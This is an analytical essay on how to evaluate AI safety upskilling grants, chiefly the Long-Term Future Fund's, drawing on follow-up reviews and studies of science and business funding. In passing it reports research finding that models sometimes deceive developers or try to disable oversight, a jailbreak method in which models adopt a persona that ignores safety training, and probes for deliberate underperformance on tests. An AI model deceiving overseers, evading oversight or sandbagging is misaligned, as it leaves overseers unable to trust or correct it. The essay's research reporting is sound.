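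The funder should judge the recipient's decisions as well as the result. It could ask for the full history of the code and a log of failed attempts, including the predictions the recipient made before each important experiment. A recipient can use AI to tidy up or invent these records, so somebody should also talk through the work with the recipient.

This kind of checking can be well worth the money. Suppose that 42 people in the example have apparently good results, and an expert spends ten hours on each at $100 an hour, for a total of $42,000. If the expert keeps the six strong people and reduces the number of others from 36 to 13.5, the funder saves $1.8 million in second grants. Real experts will reject some strong people, but they could be far less accurate than this and still save the funder more than they cost.

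A mentor or collaborator can report things that never reach a write-up. Evans, for example, knew about the deception experiment that Bailey could not publish, and Bloom knew how much of the engineering Bailey had done. Working with someone also gives a strong person a better chance of doing good work, and that chance had the largest effect in the example. But it also makes it harder to tell who did what. Bailey thought if his partner had done most of the work on the sprint project and the two had got into MATS together, he would have had two unproductive and miserable months there.

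People are easier to compare when they all do short tasks under similar conditions. Bailey learned more about his fit for interpretability research from two weeks of Nanda's sprint than from months of studying the field. But the sprint tested only one kind of work, and being a day behind his partner probably made him look worse. A funder could use a sprint to decide what someone should try next, without judging their whole career by it. Mentored programmes make such comparisons routinely, which is one reason they are a serious alternative to grants.

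A cheaper first stage can be worthwhile even if it is less accurate. Suppose the first grant is $5,000 instead of $35,000, and only 40% of the strong people and 20% of the others produce good work. The funder then makes 22 second grants and pays about $565,000 for each strong person it keeps. The Long-Term Future Fund's $1,500 grant for Joshua Clymer's first technical project was this kind of test.

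However, such a small test misses six of the ten strong people. It also works best for people who already have free time or savings, because hardly anyone can live on $5,000 for several months. A funder that relied on it would partly be selecting for financial security. The funder could reduce this problem by keeping the project short and paying a few weeks of living costs to anyone who needs them.

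### Strong people who fail the test

In the original example, four of the ten strong people do not produce good work and get no second grant. The funder cannot easily find them because they are among about 80 people with poor results, each of whom has roughly a 5% chance of being strong.

Giving all 80 another $35,000 test, followed by $80,000 for those who pass, would cost about $3.9 million and recover between two and three strong people. That is around $1.6 million each, nearly twice the cost of finding a strong person among new applicants. This would still be worthwhile if strong people were usually worth $9 million, like the hits in the earlier example, but not if most were worth $1 million. A funder with a limited budget and plenty of applicants would do better to fund new applicants, even though this is hard on the strong people it has missed.

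The harm to the person depends on what they do next. Bailey's rule was that he would leave the field if he could not get a job in it and also failed twice to get funding. If strong people have a 40% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, 16% of them will fail two in a row. The real figure is probably higher, because someone who is isolated or working in the wrong subfield will tend to fail again for the same reason, and a second funder may ask the first for an opinion.

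A software engineer who leaves at that point can usually go back to a well-paid job, with some new skills. Someone who has given up a PhD place or moved to another country loses more, and the field loses more if the person would have been exceptional.

Recipients cannot learn much from an unexplained refusal. In the 2023 discussion by Linch and colleagues, Zhang said that the fund rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants and gave only limited feedback to those it approved. But the reason matters a lot. The applicant with the lie detectors had done fairly well and narrowly missed a bar that had risen because money was short, while Bailey's sprint gave him good reason to change subject.

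A funder who has watched someone for six months should be able to tell them in a few sentences which of these applies. The funder could also suggest a different kind of work, or offer a small grant to try it. For Bailey, that might have meant a month of engineering on someone else's evaluations in mid-2023, at a fraction of the cost of another research grant.

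## What recipients went on to do

In 2021, Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to work out how the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out. By then the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He read the fund's published reasons for each grant, searched briefly for the recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and put the grant into one of five categories. (The averages in the last column follow from his totals.)

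| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | about $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | about $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | about $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | about $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | about $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | about $34,900 |

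He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He contacted few people because he wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a small part of the work.

Sempere kept nearly all his individual verdicts private because he thought most recipients had taken a reasonable risk and a bad public review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Outsiders can check only the two examples he published.

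Robert Miles received a $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He could not determine whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he considered the important question.

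The other example was $50,000 for Vyacheslav Matyuhin to run Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin said the money kept it going until it became financially independent in 2020. Sempere thought the case for its impact had changed little in three years, so he rated the grant as successful as expected.

### Which success rate to believe

Sempere summed up his results as "a 30 to 40% success rate", but his own table supports several other figures.

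| What counts as a success, and out of what | Rate |
|---|---|
| Top two categories, out of the 17 grants he could judge | 65% |
| Top two categories, out of all 23 grants | 48% |
| Top two categories, as a share of the money | 41% |
| Top two categories, out of 28, if all five excluded grants failed | 39% |
| Only grants that did better than expected, out of 23 | 26% |

The estimated success rate depends most on how the six grants with very little information are counted. They were the largest on average and took 36% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat them as failures, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures gives a success rate of 48%, which is therefore too low. Assuming that they succeeded as often as the rest gives 65%, which is probably too high, because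 people with good results usually have reason to publish them. If his other verdicts are right, the true rate for the 23 grants is probably between the two.

"As successful as expected" is also ambiguous. If a manager thinks someone has a one-in-five chance of doing useful research and the person does none, the result is roughly what the manager expected, but hardly anyone would call it a success.

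Readers drew opposite conclusions from the success rate in the review. Sempere found it disappointing at first, then thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader first thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that a low success rate is good news only if the fund has passed over safe, modest projects in favour of rare and very valuable ones, rather than simply chosen poor projects. It is impossible to tell which is true from the rate alone, and nobody had rated another funder's grants in the same way for comparison.

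The bigger problem for someone interested in study grants is that the review hardly covers them. Sempere counted only one upskilling grant among those he examined. The rest were a mixture, and some recipients in the same April 2019 round were not newcomers learning the basics. Shahar Avin, whose earlier work the Long-Term Future Fund already thought well of, received $40,000 towards a research assistant and other expenses, and the psychologist Lucius Caviola received $50,000 towards a postdoctoral position at Harvard.

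The review found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than people who had not. Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people first pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and get paid later, though he noted that this model has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it excludes anyone who can't afford to work unpaid.

In the discussion that followed, he added that conferences and workshops had generally taken place as planned. Individuals had done better than organisations, but there were few organisations. People pursuing a research direction had mostly produced visible work, and those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. He warned that he might have judged some plans vague because he knew they had failed. Hindsight could also have affected his finding about experience, since he never saw the original applications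 and did not publish a count.

### The evaluation the fund promised

The fund's managers had long wanted to follow up their grants. In the fund's early years, a reader asked about their plans, and one manager replied that proper follow-up needed more continuous attention than any of them could give. The manager thought the fund might hire someone half-time to do it and, until then, planned to look closely at earlier grants when their recipients applied again.

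Checking on recipients when they apply for renewal is efficient because the result affects whether they are funded again. But a fund that checks only then misses the clearest failures and many of the clearest successes, because people who give up on AI safety or find a good job have no reason to reapply.

In 2023, another reader asked what share of upskilling recipients were doing valuable work in the field several years later. The fund had no public data to share. Its managers had done some light internal checks and thought the grants were "often pretty useful" for speeding people up and getting them into valuable work, sometimes in a different area from the one they had studied. They were evaluating past grants, including upskilling grants, and hoped to share figures within a few months. They were trying to have outside groups do most of this work to reduce bias. One reader said that other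 grantmakers would be extremely interested in the results, because the success rate would affect how often they recommended this route.

That evaluation does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. When EA Funds closed the fund in August, it explained the managers' reasons at length but gave no figures on what recipients did afterwards. The launch announcement for the successor fund describes the old one as "highly impactful" and gives the number of grants and the total spent. It also says, without giving a number, that many good people, projects and organisations received their first money from the fund.

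Outside assessments have not established how many study grants led to careers. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the organisation evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it when advising donors. That decision is little evidence of the number, because a donor can reasonably trust a fund's judgement without knowing it.

The closest thing to a count is an informal one in a forum comment. The commenter spent no more than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. The commenter found at least 14 doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks, and could not work out what the other four were doing.

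Fourteen out of 18 is 78%, which would be an impressive rate, but the commenter did not explain how the 18 were chosen. Even if they were chosen at random, the margin of error would run from about 55% to 91%. "Relevant" also covers a wide range of work, from safety research to organising student groups. The commenter took the result as moderate evidence that the fund's recipients were not being drawn into the field and then stranded. Someone replied that this was the wrong group to check, since grant winners are the most persistent and accomplished applicants and so the least likely to end up stranded.

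### Six recipients with public careers

The fund's public list for January 2022 to April 2023 has about 260 entries. The six people in the table below received money for study, a career change or early research. They were chosen because their later work is easy to find, so they show what can follow such a grant but not how often it does.

| Recipient | Decided | Amount | Purpose of the grant | Later work |
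|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | February 2022 | $30,103 | Research on AI safety | Co-founded and leads Apollo Research |
| Dan Valentine | September 2022 | $25,000 | A year's move into technical alignment research | Published research on debate between AI models |
| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2022 | $20,000 | Six months on preventing hidden messages in AI systems' readable representations | Interpretability research at Anthropic |
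| Anshuman Radhakrishnan | October 2022 | $55,000 | Six months of further upskilling in machine learning | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Joseph Bloom | February 2023 | $50,000 | Six months on circuits in decision transformers | Interpretability tools, then the UK AI Security Institute |
| Rusheb Shah | March 2023 | $50,000 | Six months of upskilling through self-study and work with researchers | Testing models for deception at Apollo Research |

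The recipients had different amounts of prior experience. Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen, and Bloom had already published the results that impressed Thomas Larsen. Radhakrishnan's grant was to continue his upskilling, so he had already begun. The fund's one-line descriptions include almost no background on Cunningham, Shah or Valentine, so it is hard to judge how much risk the fund was taking on them.

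In May 2022 Hobbhahn received a second grant, of $50,000, to pilot a programme that would approach promising people and encourage them to move into AI safety. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, where Shah later joined him. Apollo's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), which Shah co-wrote, showed that several leading models would sometimes deceive their developers or try to disable oversight when that helped them reach a goal they had been given.

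Shah's first prominent paper had come sooner, in November 2023, eight months after the fund approved his grant. The paper, on which he was lead author, described how to get around models' safety training by having them adopt a persona willing to ignore it. His co-authors included Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had received $32,000 from the fund that April to extend his time at MATS.

Radhakrishnan and Valentine also co-authored *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which tests a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who has not read the story picks the answer that seems right. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The paper won an award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.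 By then Radhakrishnan was at Anthropic. In July 2023, nine months after the fund approved his grant, he was lead author of an Anthropic paper on making a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches its answers.

Because of these shared papers and employers, the six careers are not independent evidence. If one recipient starts an organisation and another joins it, an evaluator who counts two independent successes will be too confident in the result. The field was small, and people who had met through the same courses and programmes often hired or worked with one another.

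Bloom received more funding soon after his grant, and Anthropic's interpretability team mentioned his work in an update that May. He and several collaborators later wrote SAELens, an open-source library for interpretability research. At the AI Security Institute, he led a team that examined models' internal activity for signs that they were deliberately performing badly on tests.

### An interpretability result and a disagreement about it

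SAELens is a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, the subject of probably the best-known research by recipients of these grants. A language model's internal activity is hard to interpret because each part of the network is involved in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that learns to rewrite this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature stands for, such as a particular place or a kind of programming error.

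Cunningham was first author of an influential 2023 paper on the method. The fund had also been giving one of his co-authors, Logan Smith, $40,000 every six months for two years. According to the fund's lists, Smith's grants were for language-model tools to help alignment researchers and for work on how a model's values form during training, while Cunningham's was for work on hidden messages. Neither man's best-known result came from the project described in his grant, so an evaluator who checked only whether they had completed those projects might have rated both lower.

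Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic had published similar research, to great excitement, and had hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's May 2024 paper applying the method to one of its commercial models, has at least three of the fund's former recipients among its authors: Cunningham, Callum McDougall and Monte MacDiarmid. McDougall had shared a $125,000 grant with two others in May 2022 to study modularity in neural networks, and MacDiarmid had shared a $40,000 grant to turn research on steering language models into an academic paper.

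Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the fund's account, thought sparse autoencoders were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety, who saw a private draft, strongly disagreed with how he presented the independent researchers' part in it. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method, which the independent work did not. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it.

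This dispute doesn't affect a count of how many of the researchers got jobs, but an evaluator who wants to know how valuable their research was has to consider it, and may need to ask several experts who disagree.

The fund later gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he worked on technical research to support AI governance. He had perfect undergraduate grades, had done research internships and had started Stanford's AI alignment group, but some managers doubted his proposed research directions and were unsure about paying for master's degrees in general. They compared him with MATS graduates close to the funding bar, and judged him better than the typical MATS graduate at setting his own direction and motivating himself.

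Mukobi reported that the money let him spend time on research instead of part-time jobs. He produced several publications, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him. He also graduated a term early and did not need the whole grant. These are excellent results for a student, but he started well ahead of most applicants for study grants.

Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant for computing power led to a published paper and a benchmark, a standard test that other researchers can run. He found that models trained to recognise when an answer follows instructions on easy tasks did not reliably do so on hard ones, even when they seemed to have the necessary knowledge. They tended to favour answers that resembled ordinary internet text. Clymer later worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The fund chose both cases as highlights for donors, so they too are a selection of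 people who did well.

One researcher, who said they had benefited a lot from early-career funding, took a less favourable view. In a forum discussion, they wrote that many people in their MATS group had received grants to continue their research and that relatively little seemed to have come of it. They compared grantmaking to choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Funders had made many of these grants without getting any field-changing research, which the researcher saw as a small reason to make fewer. They did not want funders to stop, but thought the bar should be higher.

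Another participant replied that most of the grants were a poor test of whether newcomers could have important new ideas, because funders had not given them enough time or contact with experienced researchers. This person wanted funders to commit to at least two years at the start, require fewer outputs, and base decisions on how someone's thinking had developed. That might help with the most theoretical work, where a few months is rarely enough, but it would cost several times as much per person. The first researcher had no statistics on the grants and relied on the people they had met, so neither side could say how many recipients had produced something worthwhile.

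### People who left or cannot be traced

Accounts by people who gave up are rare. The fullest is *I'm leaving AI alignment*, in which Richard Möhn, who was not a Long-Term Future Fund recipient, describes his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. He had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020 thanks to Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. He then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and another fund, and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising source of money and no organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

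Möhn blamed nobody else and thought people had treated him well. He thought his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not built strong enough relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. He had settled on $5,000 a month, which sounded like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. He had to pay his own social insurance from it and save for periods without income. If he received that amount throughout, the nine months cost about $45,000, roughly what the funders in the table gave people who are now well known.

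Despite the title of his post, Möhn may not have left the field. He stopped doing alignment research but seems to have found other work that helps people in it. His LessWrong profile now refers to projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, an organisation that receives and manages grants on behalf of AI safety projects. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ashgro handled the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Robert Miles and to Alignment Ecosystem Development. An evaluator could therefore count Möhn as a failure or a success, depending on whether they read only his post or only his profile.

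The fund's recipients are hardest to trace when it never published their names. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. About 70 other grants are listed publicly under "Anonymous", including one of $110,000 for a year of upskilling. Together these make up more than a third of the 327 grants the fund made in that period. In the following 11 months, 13 grantees asked for no public report and 25 asked for anonymity.

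Most of the anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, so they are probably more common among the small grants to beginners than on the whole list. Some are anonymous for good reasons. One fund manager was especially sympathetic to people very early in their careers, who might not want a small grant to link them publicly to effective altruism before they had decided what to do. But Zhang came to like anonymous grants somewhat less because he suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because having a public funder was a nuisance, though at least one other manager disagreed.

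The fund can evaluate the anonymous grants because it knows who received them, but nobody else can do a proper evaluation. A researcher working from the public list would have to leave out more than a third of the grants, and would also miss people who had common names, no website or no interest in being found. Someone who returned to an ordinary job after three months of study will usually be harder to find than someone who joined Anthropic, so the people the researcher did find would look more successful than the full group.

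### How to keep a useful record

A funder can avoid most of these problems by fixing the list of people before it knows how they will do. Everyone who gets a grant goes on the list on the day of the decision, with the amount, the purpose, a short note on their track record and the grant manager's forecast. Nobody is removed for failing to reply or for moving to another field. People who want privacy stay on the private list and are included in the funder's totals. EA Funds plans something similar for the Transformative AI Fund, which will leave private grants out of its public database but count them in its regular reports.

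The funder should then ask everyone the same few questions one year and three years after the grant ends:

- What is your main work, who pays for it, and roughly how many hours a week do you spend on AI safety?
- What have you finished since the grant that someone else could look at?
- Which jobs, programmes and grants in the field have you applied for, and what happened?
- If you have left the field or changed direction, when and why?

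Checking on recipients twice, one year and three years after the grant, is better than checking once. Jay Bailey, for example, would have looked like a disappointment in mid-2023 and a success by the end of that year. After one year, most people have had time to find a job or go back to their old one, and after three it should be clearer whether they have stayed.

The funder also needs to decide in advance how to classify the answers. Research, policy work, support for other people's projects, and work that mainly makes AI more powerful should be separate categories, so that readers who value them differently can weigh the results themselves. This scheme would classify Möhn as having left research for a support role.

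Astral Codex Ten, a small funder, asked its first group of recipients for updates after three years and its second after one. Many people said the request had gone to their spam folder, and many had not replied when the blog published the results. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* lists the grants in order and marks those without an update, so readers can at least see which updates are missing.

Missing replies can greatly change the estimate of how many recipients went on to work in AI safety. If a funder writes to 100 former recipients, 60 reply, and 45 of those work in the field, the rate among people who replied is 75%, but the rate for the whole group could be anything from 45% to 85%. The funder can narrow this range with little work by picking ten of the 40 who didn't reply at random and trying hard to reach them, by phone or through their referees. If three of the ten work in the field,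 the best estimate is that 12 of the 40 do, which gives 57% overall. This estimate is much more useful than the 75% figure, even though it adds only ten conversations.

A funder should also follow up with rejected applicants, because otherwise it has nothing to compare its recipients' outcomes with. It does not need to follow all of them. Those who scored within about half a point of the funding bar are the most informative, since they were most like the people who narrowly got money. Rejected applicants have less reason to reply than recipients do, so the application form should ask for permission to contact them later, and the funder could pay them a small sum for answering.

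None of this is very expensive. If each reply takes half an hour to chase, read and record, a fund that makes 250 grants a year would need about 250 hours a year to cover both dates. At $100 an hour that is $25,000, or about 0.3% of the $9.1 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in the year to March 2023. Including a similar number of near-misses and paying $50 for each reply would bring the total to about $100,000, or 1.1%. The work would still have been a burden for a fund with around 1.5 full-time staff, which is a good reason to have someone else do it.

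An outside evaluator would also have less reason to judge results generously. *Improving impact infrastructure in the talent space*, a study of organisations that help people have more impact through their careers, suggests a standard set of indicators and recommends looking into an independent evaluation agency. It cites a 2024 finding that Coefficient Giving and EA Funds supplied 80% of the money in this area, so an agreement between those two on standards would have covered most of the funding. Coefficient Giving has since noticed that the career programmes applying to it track their results in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Those standards could also apply to its grants to individuals.

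A first evaluation could use grants that have already been made. The Long-Term Future Fund decided every grant on its 2022 and early 2023 list more than three years ago. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that gathers AI safety grants from public sources, could help an outside researcher find the named recipients and any later funding they received. Only EA Funds can readily supply the names of recipients kept private and the rejected applications, and these recipients and applicants will be easier to reach now than in another three years.

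## How much of a recipient's later success the grant explains

Suppose someone gets a six-month upskilling grant and two years later has a research job at an AI safety organisation. The fund may have picked a person who would have got the job anyway. Or the grant may have paid for months of study that the person needed to become good enough. The study may also have mattered little, and the person may have succeeded mainly because being chosen for the grant impressed the next funder or gave them the confidence to keep applying.

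All three explanations can be partly true of the same person, but they have different consequences for a funder. If most recipients would have succeeded anyway, the fund is good at picking talented people, but its money adds little. If the months of study caused their success, the fund should keep paying for them. If being chosen led employers and other funders to favor recipients, some of them got jobs or grants that would otherwise have gone to equally good people, and the field gained less than their careers suggest.

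To learn how much a grant contributed to recipients' success, a funder needs to know what happened to similar people who did not get one. If those people did just as well, the recipients' success reflects good selection. If they did worse, the funder can ask an expert who doesn't know who had a grant to compare the two groups' work. Better work from the recipients would suggest that the money and time helped. If the recipients' work is no better, but they apply for more opportunities and win more of them, being chosen for the grant is the likelier reason for their success.

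### Applicants just above and just below the line

Studies of science funding come closest to comparing grant recipients with similar people who didn't get a grant. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so luck largely decides which applicants near the cut-off are funded. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able, so if their careers later diverge, the grant is probably the cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

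Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used this method to study every application for a postdoctoral fellowship from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. That implies roughly six papers with the fellowship and five without, so crediting the fellowship with all six would overstate its effect sixfold.

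*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) later estimated that the same kind of fellowship raised the chance of winning another NIH award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. For an R01, the agency's main grant to independent researchers, the increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points. So 100 fellowships would produce about five additional R01 holders, even if many more of the 100 fellows won one.

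Some studies find no effect on output. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian medical researchers who won these grants did not increase their publications or citations any more than rejected applicants did. When the paper combined this result with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, it found a small effect, but attributed it to the natural progress of young scientists who already published a lot.

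Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found in *The Matthew effect in science funding* that a grant can change a researcher's career without changing their work. (The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of people who have already won something to win more.) They studied a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhDs. The funder ranked applicants and applied a strict cut-off. The table compares the rank just above the cut-off with the rank just below it. The third row follows from the first two.

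| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won one, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original award. But winning did not visibly increase their publications or citations. Narrow losers were less likely to enter the later competition, and most of that gap came from people who stayed in academia but did not apply.

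If the narrow losers had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant. That would close nearly a third of the gap. The rest may come from reviewers who were impressed by the first award, but Bol and colleagues could not rule out that the first grant gave winners time to write a better second proposal.

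The Dutch winners went on to receive many grants and professorships, but at least among applicants near the cutoff, much of that success came from having won. Their later success therefore doesn't by itself show that the reviewers chose well. AI safety funders face the same problem when they point to former recipients who later won bigger grants, especially if the same few funders made both decisions.

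### When the people who lost seem to do better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005, 561 who narrowly won one and 623 who narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, including past publications and citations.

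Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near-misses did more influential work. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. But a near-miss also raised the chance of leaving the system permanently by about 12.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure had probably made those who stayed better scientists.

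The same pattern can appear without anyone improving if weaker researchers in the rejected group drop out. Suppose each group contains 50 people whose papers are hits 20% of the time and 50 whose papers are hits 10% of the time, for an average of 15%. If 20 of the weaker people in the rejected group drop out, the average among those who remain rises to just over 16%. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing some of the least successful winners until the two groups had shrunk equally. The rejected group still did better, but by a smaller margin.

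A much larger replication suggests that dropping out is the better explanation. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. It again found that, near the funding cutoff, unfunded applicants who reapplied five years later had higher citation rates than funded ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers also included applicants near the cutoff who had not reapplied.

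The same study gives the best estimate of how much selection matters. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who got a first grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the estimated effect of the grant was about 3 points. If the effect is similar for stronger and weaker applicants, about 8 of the 11 points in the overall gap come from differences between the applicants that existed before the grant. The 3-point estimate is uncertain, and the analysis leaves about a 9% chance that the grant did not help.

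These funders were therefore fairly good at picking people who would do well later, and the grants themselves added less than a simple comparison suggests. The remaining advantage came mostly from applying again. The researchers estimated that an average applicant had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after winning a grant and a 29% chance after being rejected. Earlier winners did not get better review scores. The effect varied by funder and was much smaller overall than in the Netherlands.

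In AI safety, the lesson about dropouts applies to rejected applicants as well as recipients. Rejected applicants who later succeed make a fund's judgement look poor, but some of those who went back to their old careers might have stayed in the field with a little money or encouragement.

### Why a study stipend may work differently

The scientists in these studies had doctorates or were close to them, and most had an academic salary whether or not they won. A beginner who doesn't get a stipend may have to keep a full-time job and never attempt the work, so the money could matter much more to a beginner than to a Dutch postdoc. It could also matter less, if the beginner has savings and would have taken the six months anyway.

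An R01 in the study was also worth nearly 40 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $35,000. An extra $1.3 million pays for equipment and assistants for somebody who already runs a laboratory, while $35,000 mostly pays for the recipient's time. So there is no reason to expect the effect to shrink in proportion to the size of the grant.

Papers and citations are also poor measures of a study grant's effect. The grant should first affect whether the recipient enters the field, and someone who becomes an engineer at a safety organisation may never publish much. Grants to established scientists differ because nearly all of those recipients are already in their field.

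How much a grant helps someone get later opportunities probably depends on who makes the selection. An earlier award can sway a fund manager deciding on a renewal, but a mentor who sets applicants a research task, as Neel Nanda did at MATS, can mostly ignore it. Having been chosen for a grant should therefore matter more for people who rely on successive grants than for those who apply for jobs with demanding practical tests.

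Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line measures a grant's average effect on borderline applicants. The biggest limitation of this method is that it can't measure the effect on the rare big successes that hits-based giving relies on. A few of those people may have been borderline, but no study of a few hundred applicants could measure an effect on so few people. Others scored far above the line, where there are no similar rejected applicants to compare them with.

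### A lottery among Nigerian entrepreneurs

Business grants are a closer parallel in one respect, because many applicants have never done what they want money for. In 2011, Nigeria's government launched a competition for people aged 40 or under who wanted to start or expand a business. It attracted almost 24,000 applications. Judges narrowed these down to a group of semi-finalists and gave prizes to the highest scorers. A lottery then chose more winners from the remaining semi-finalists. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) used this lottery to measure the effect of the money.

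The lottery picked 729 winners from 1,841 semi-finalists, and the average prize was about $50,000. Because the winners were drawn at random, selection cannot explain why they did better. Three years after applying, winners who had wanted to start a new business were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running one. They were also 23 points more likely to have a firm with at least ten workers; 11% of the losers had one.

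McKenzie also found that winners bought more equipment and hired more people, but did not gain better networks, more mentors, more confidence or more money from other sources. This is good evidence for the second explanation, that the money itself made the difference.

Part of the effect is unsurprising, since $50,000 can keep a weak business open for a while. McKenzie's three-year survey took place 12 to 18 months after the last payments, and a later survey, during a recession, still found benefits, though smaller ones. A fund for AI safety researchers should also wait until well after its payments end to measure results, because someone living on its grant will nearly always count as working in the field.

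Although the money helped the winners considerably, the judges' scores did not predict the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with the outcomes of more than 1,050 winners and a similar number of non-winners. Twenty trained judges had scored detailed business plans, averaging 13,000 words, on ten criteria.

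Machine-learning models with 566 possible predictors were little better at predicting which firms would succeed than simple models based on a few facts such as age and sex. A short test of abstract reasoning often did as well on its own, according to the World Bank's *Can predicting successful entrepreneurship go beyond "choose smart guys in their 30s"?* Even the best models typically identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth.

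Picking a tenth of the firms at random would find about 10% of the top ones. The best models found roughly twice as many, which is a large gain for a hits-based funder, but they still missed four out of five top firms.

All of these applicants had already got through a first round and a training course, so the result shows how hard it is to rank the people who remain. Judges may still be able to recognise a hopeless application. McKenzie and Sansone also mention a smaller competition in Ghana in which judges' scores did partly predict success. AI safety fund managers may do better than the Nigerian judges, since they can read an applicant's code and call referees, while the judges saw only anonymous plans. But without results for each score, nobody can tell whether applicants whom fund managers score at 3.5 go on to do better than those they score at 2.9.

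The two Nigerian studies together suggest that a grant programme can do a lot of good even if its judges cannot pick the best applicants. If a fund's recipients do well, its scoring may not be the reason.

### Follow-ups without a comparison group

Public records of small grants to unproven people mostly describe what recipients did. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* reports how the first group of recipients rated their progress after one year, on a scale out of 10 where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Such a rating measures progress against the recipient's own expectations, so a modest plan that went well can score higher than an ambitious one that achieved more.

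The three-year updates show how hard it is to tell how much a grant contributed to a recipient's later success. One recipient got help with interviews for a professorship, and now leads AI safety research at what Astral Codex Ten calls a good university. The help may have been decisive, but the recipient might have got the job without it. Another wanted time to reorient and do research before a PhD, and seems to have started one.

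A third group set out to build software for checking the design of drug trials. After GPT-4 appeared, they switched to AI safety, and two of them later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. They had also received money from the FTX Future Fund, so two funders could each count the same success. A fourth recipient, who had planned an automated tutoring system, says the grant led directly to a start-up. Recipients know things about their own decisions that outsiders don't, but they cannot observe what they would have done without the money.

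Astral Codex Ten's 2025 round could provide a better comparison. The blog turned down some good ideas because it had run out of money or had a complicated conflict of interest. Neither reason has much to do with the applicant's ability, so these applicants would be a much fairer comparison group than people with weak proposals. The comparison would require a record of why the blog rejected each applicant.

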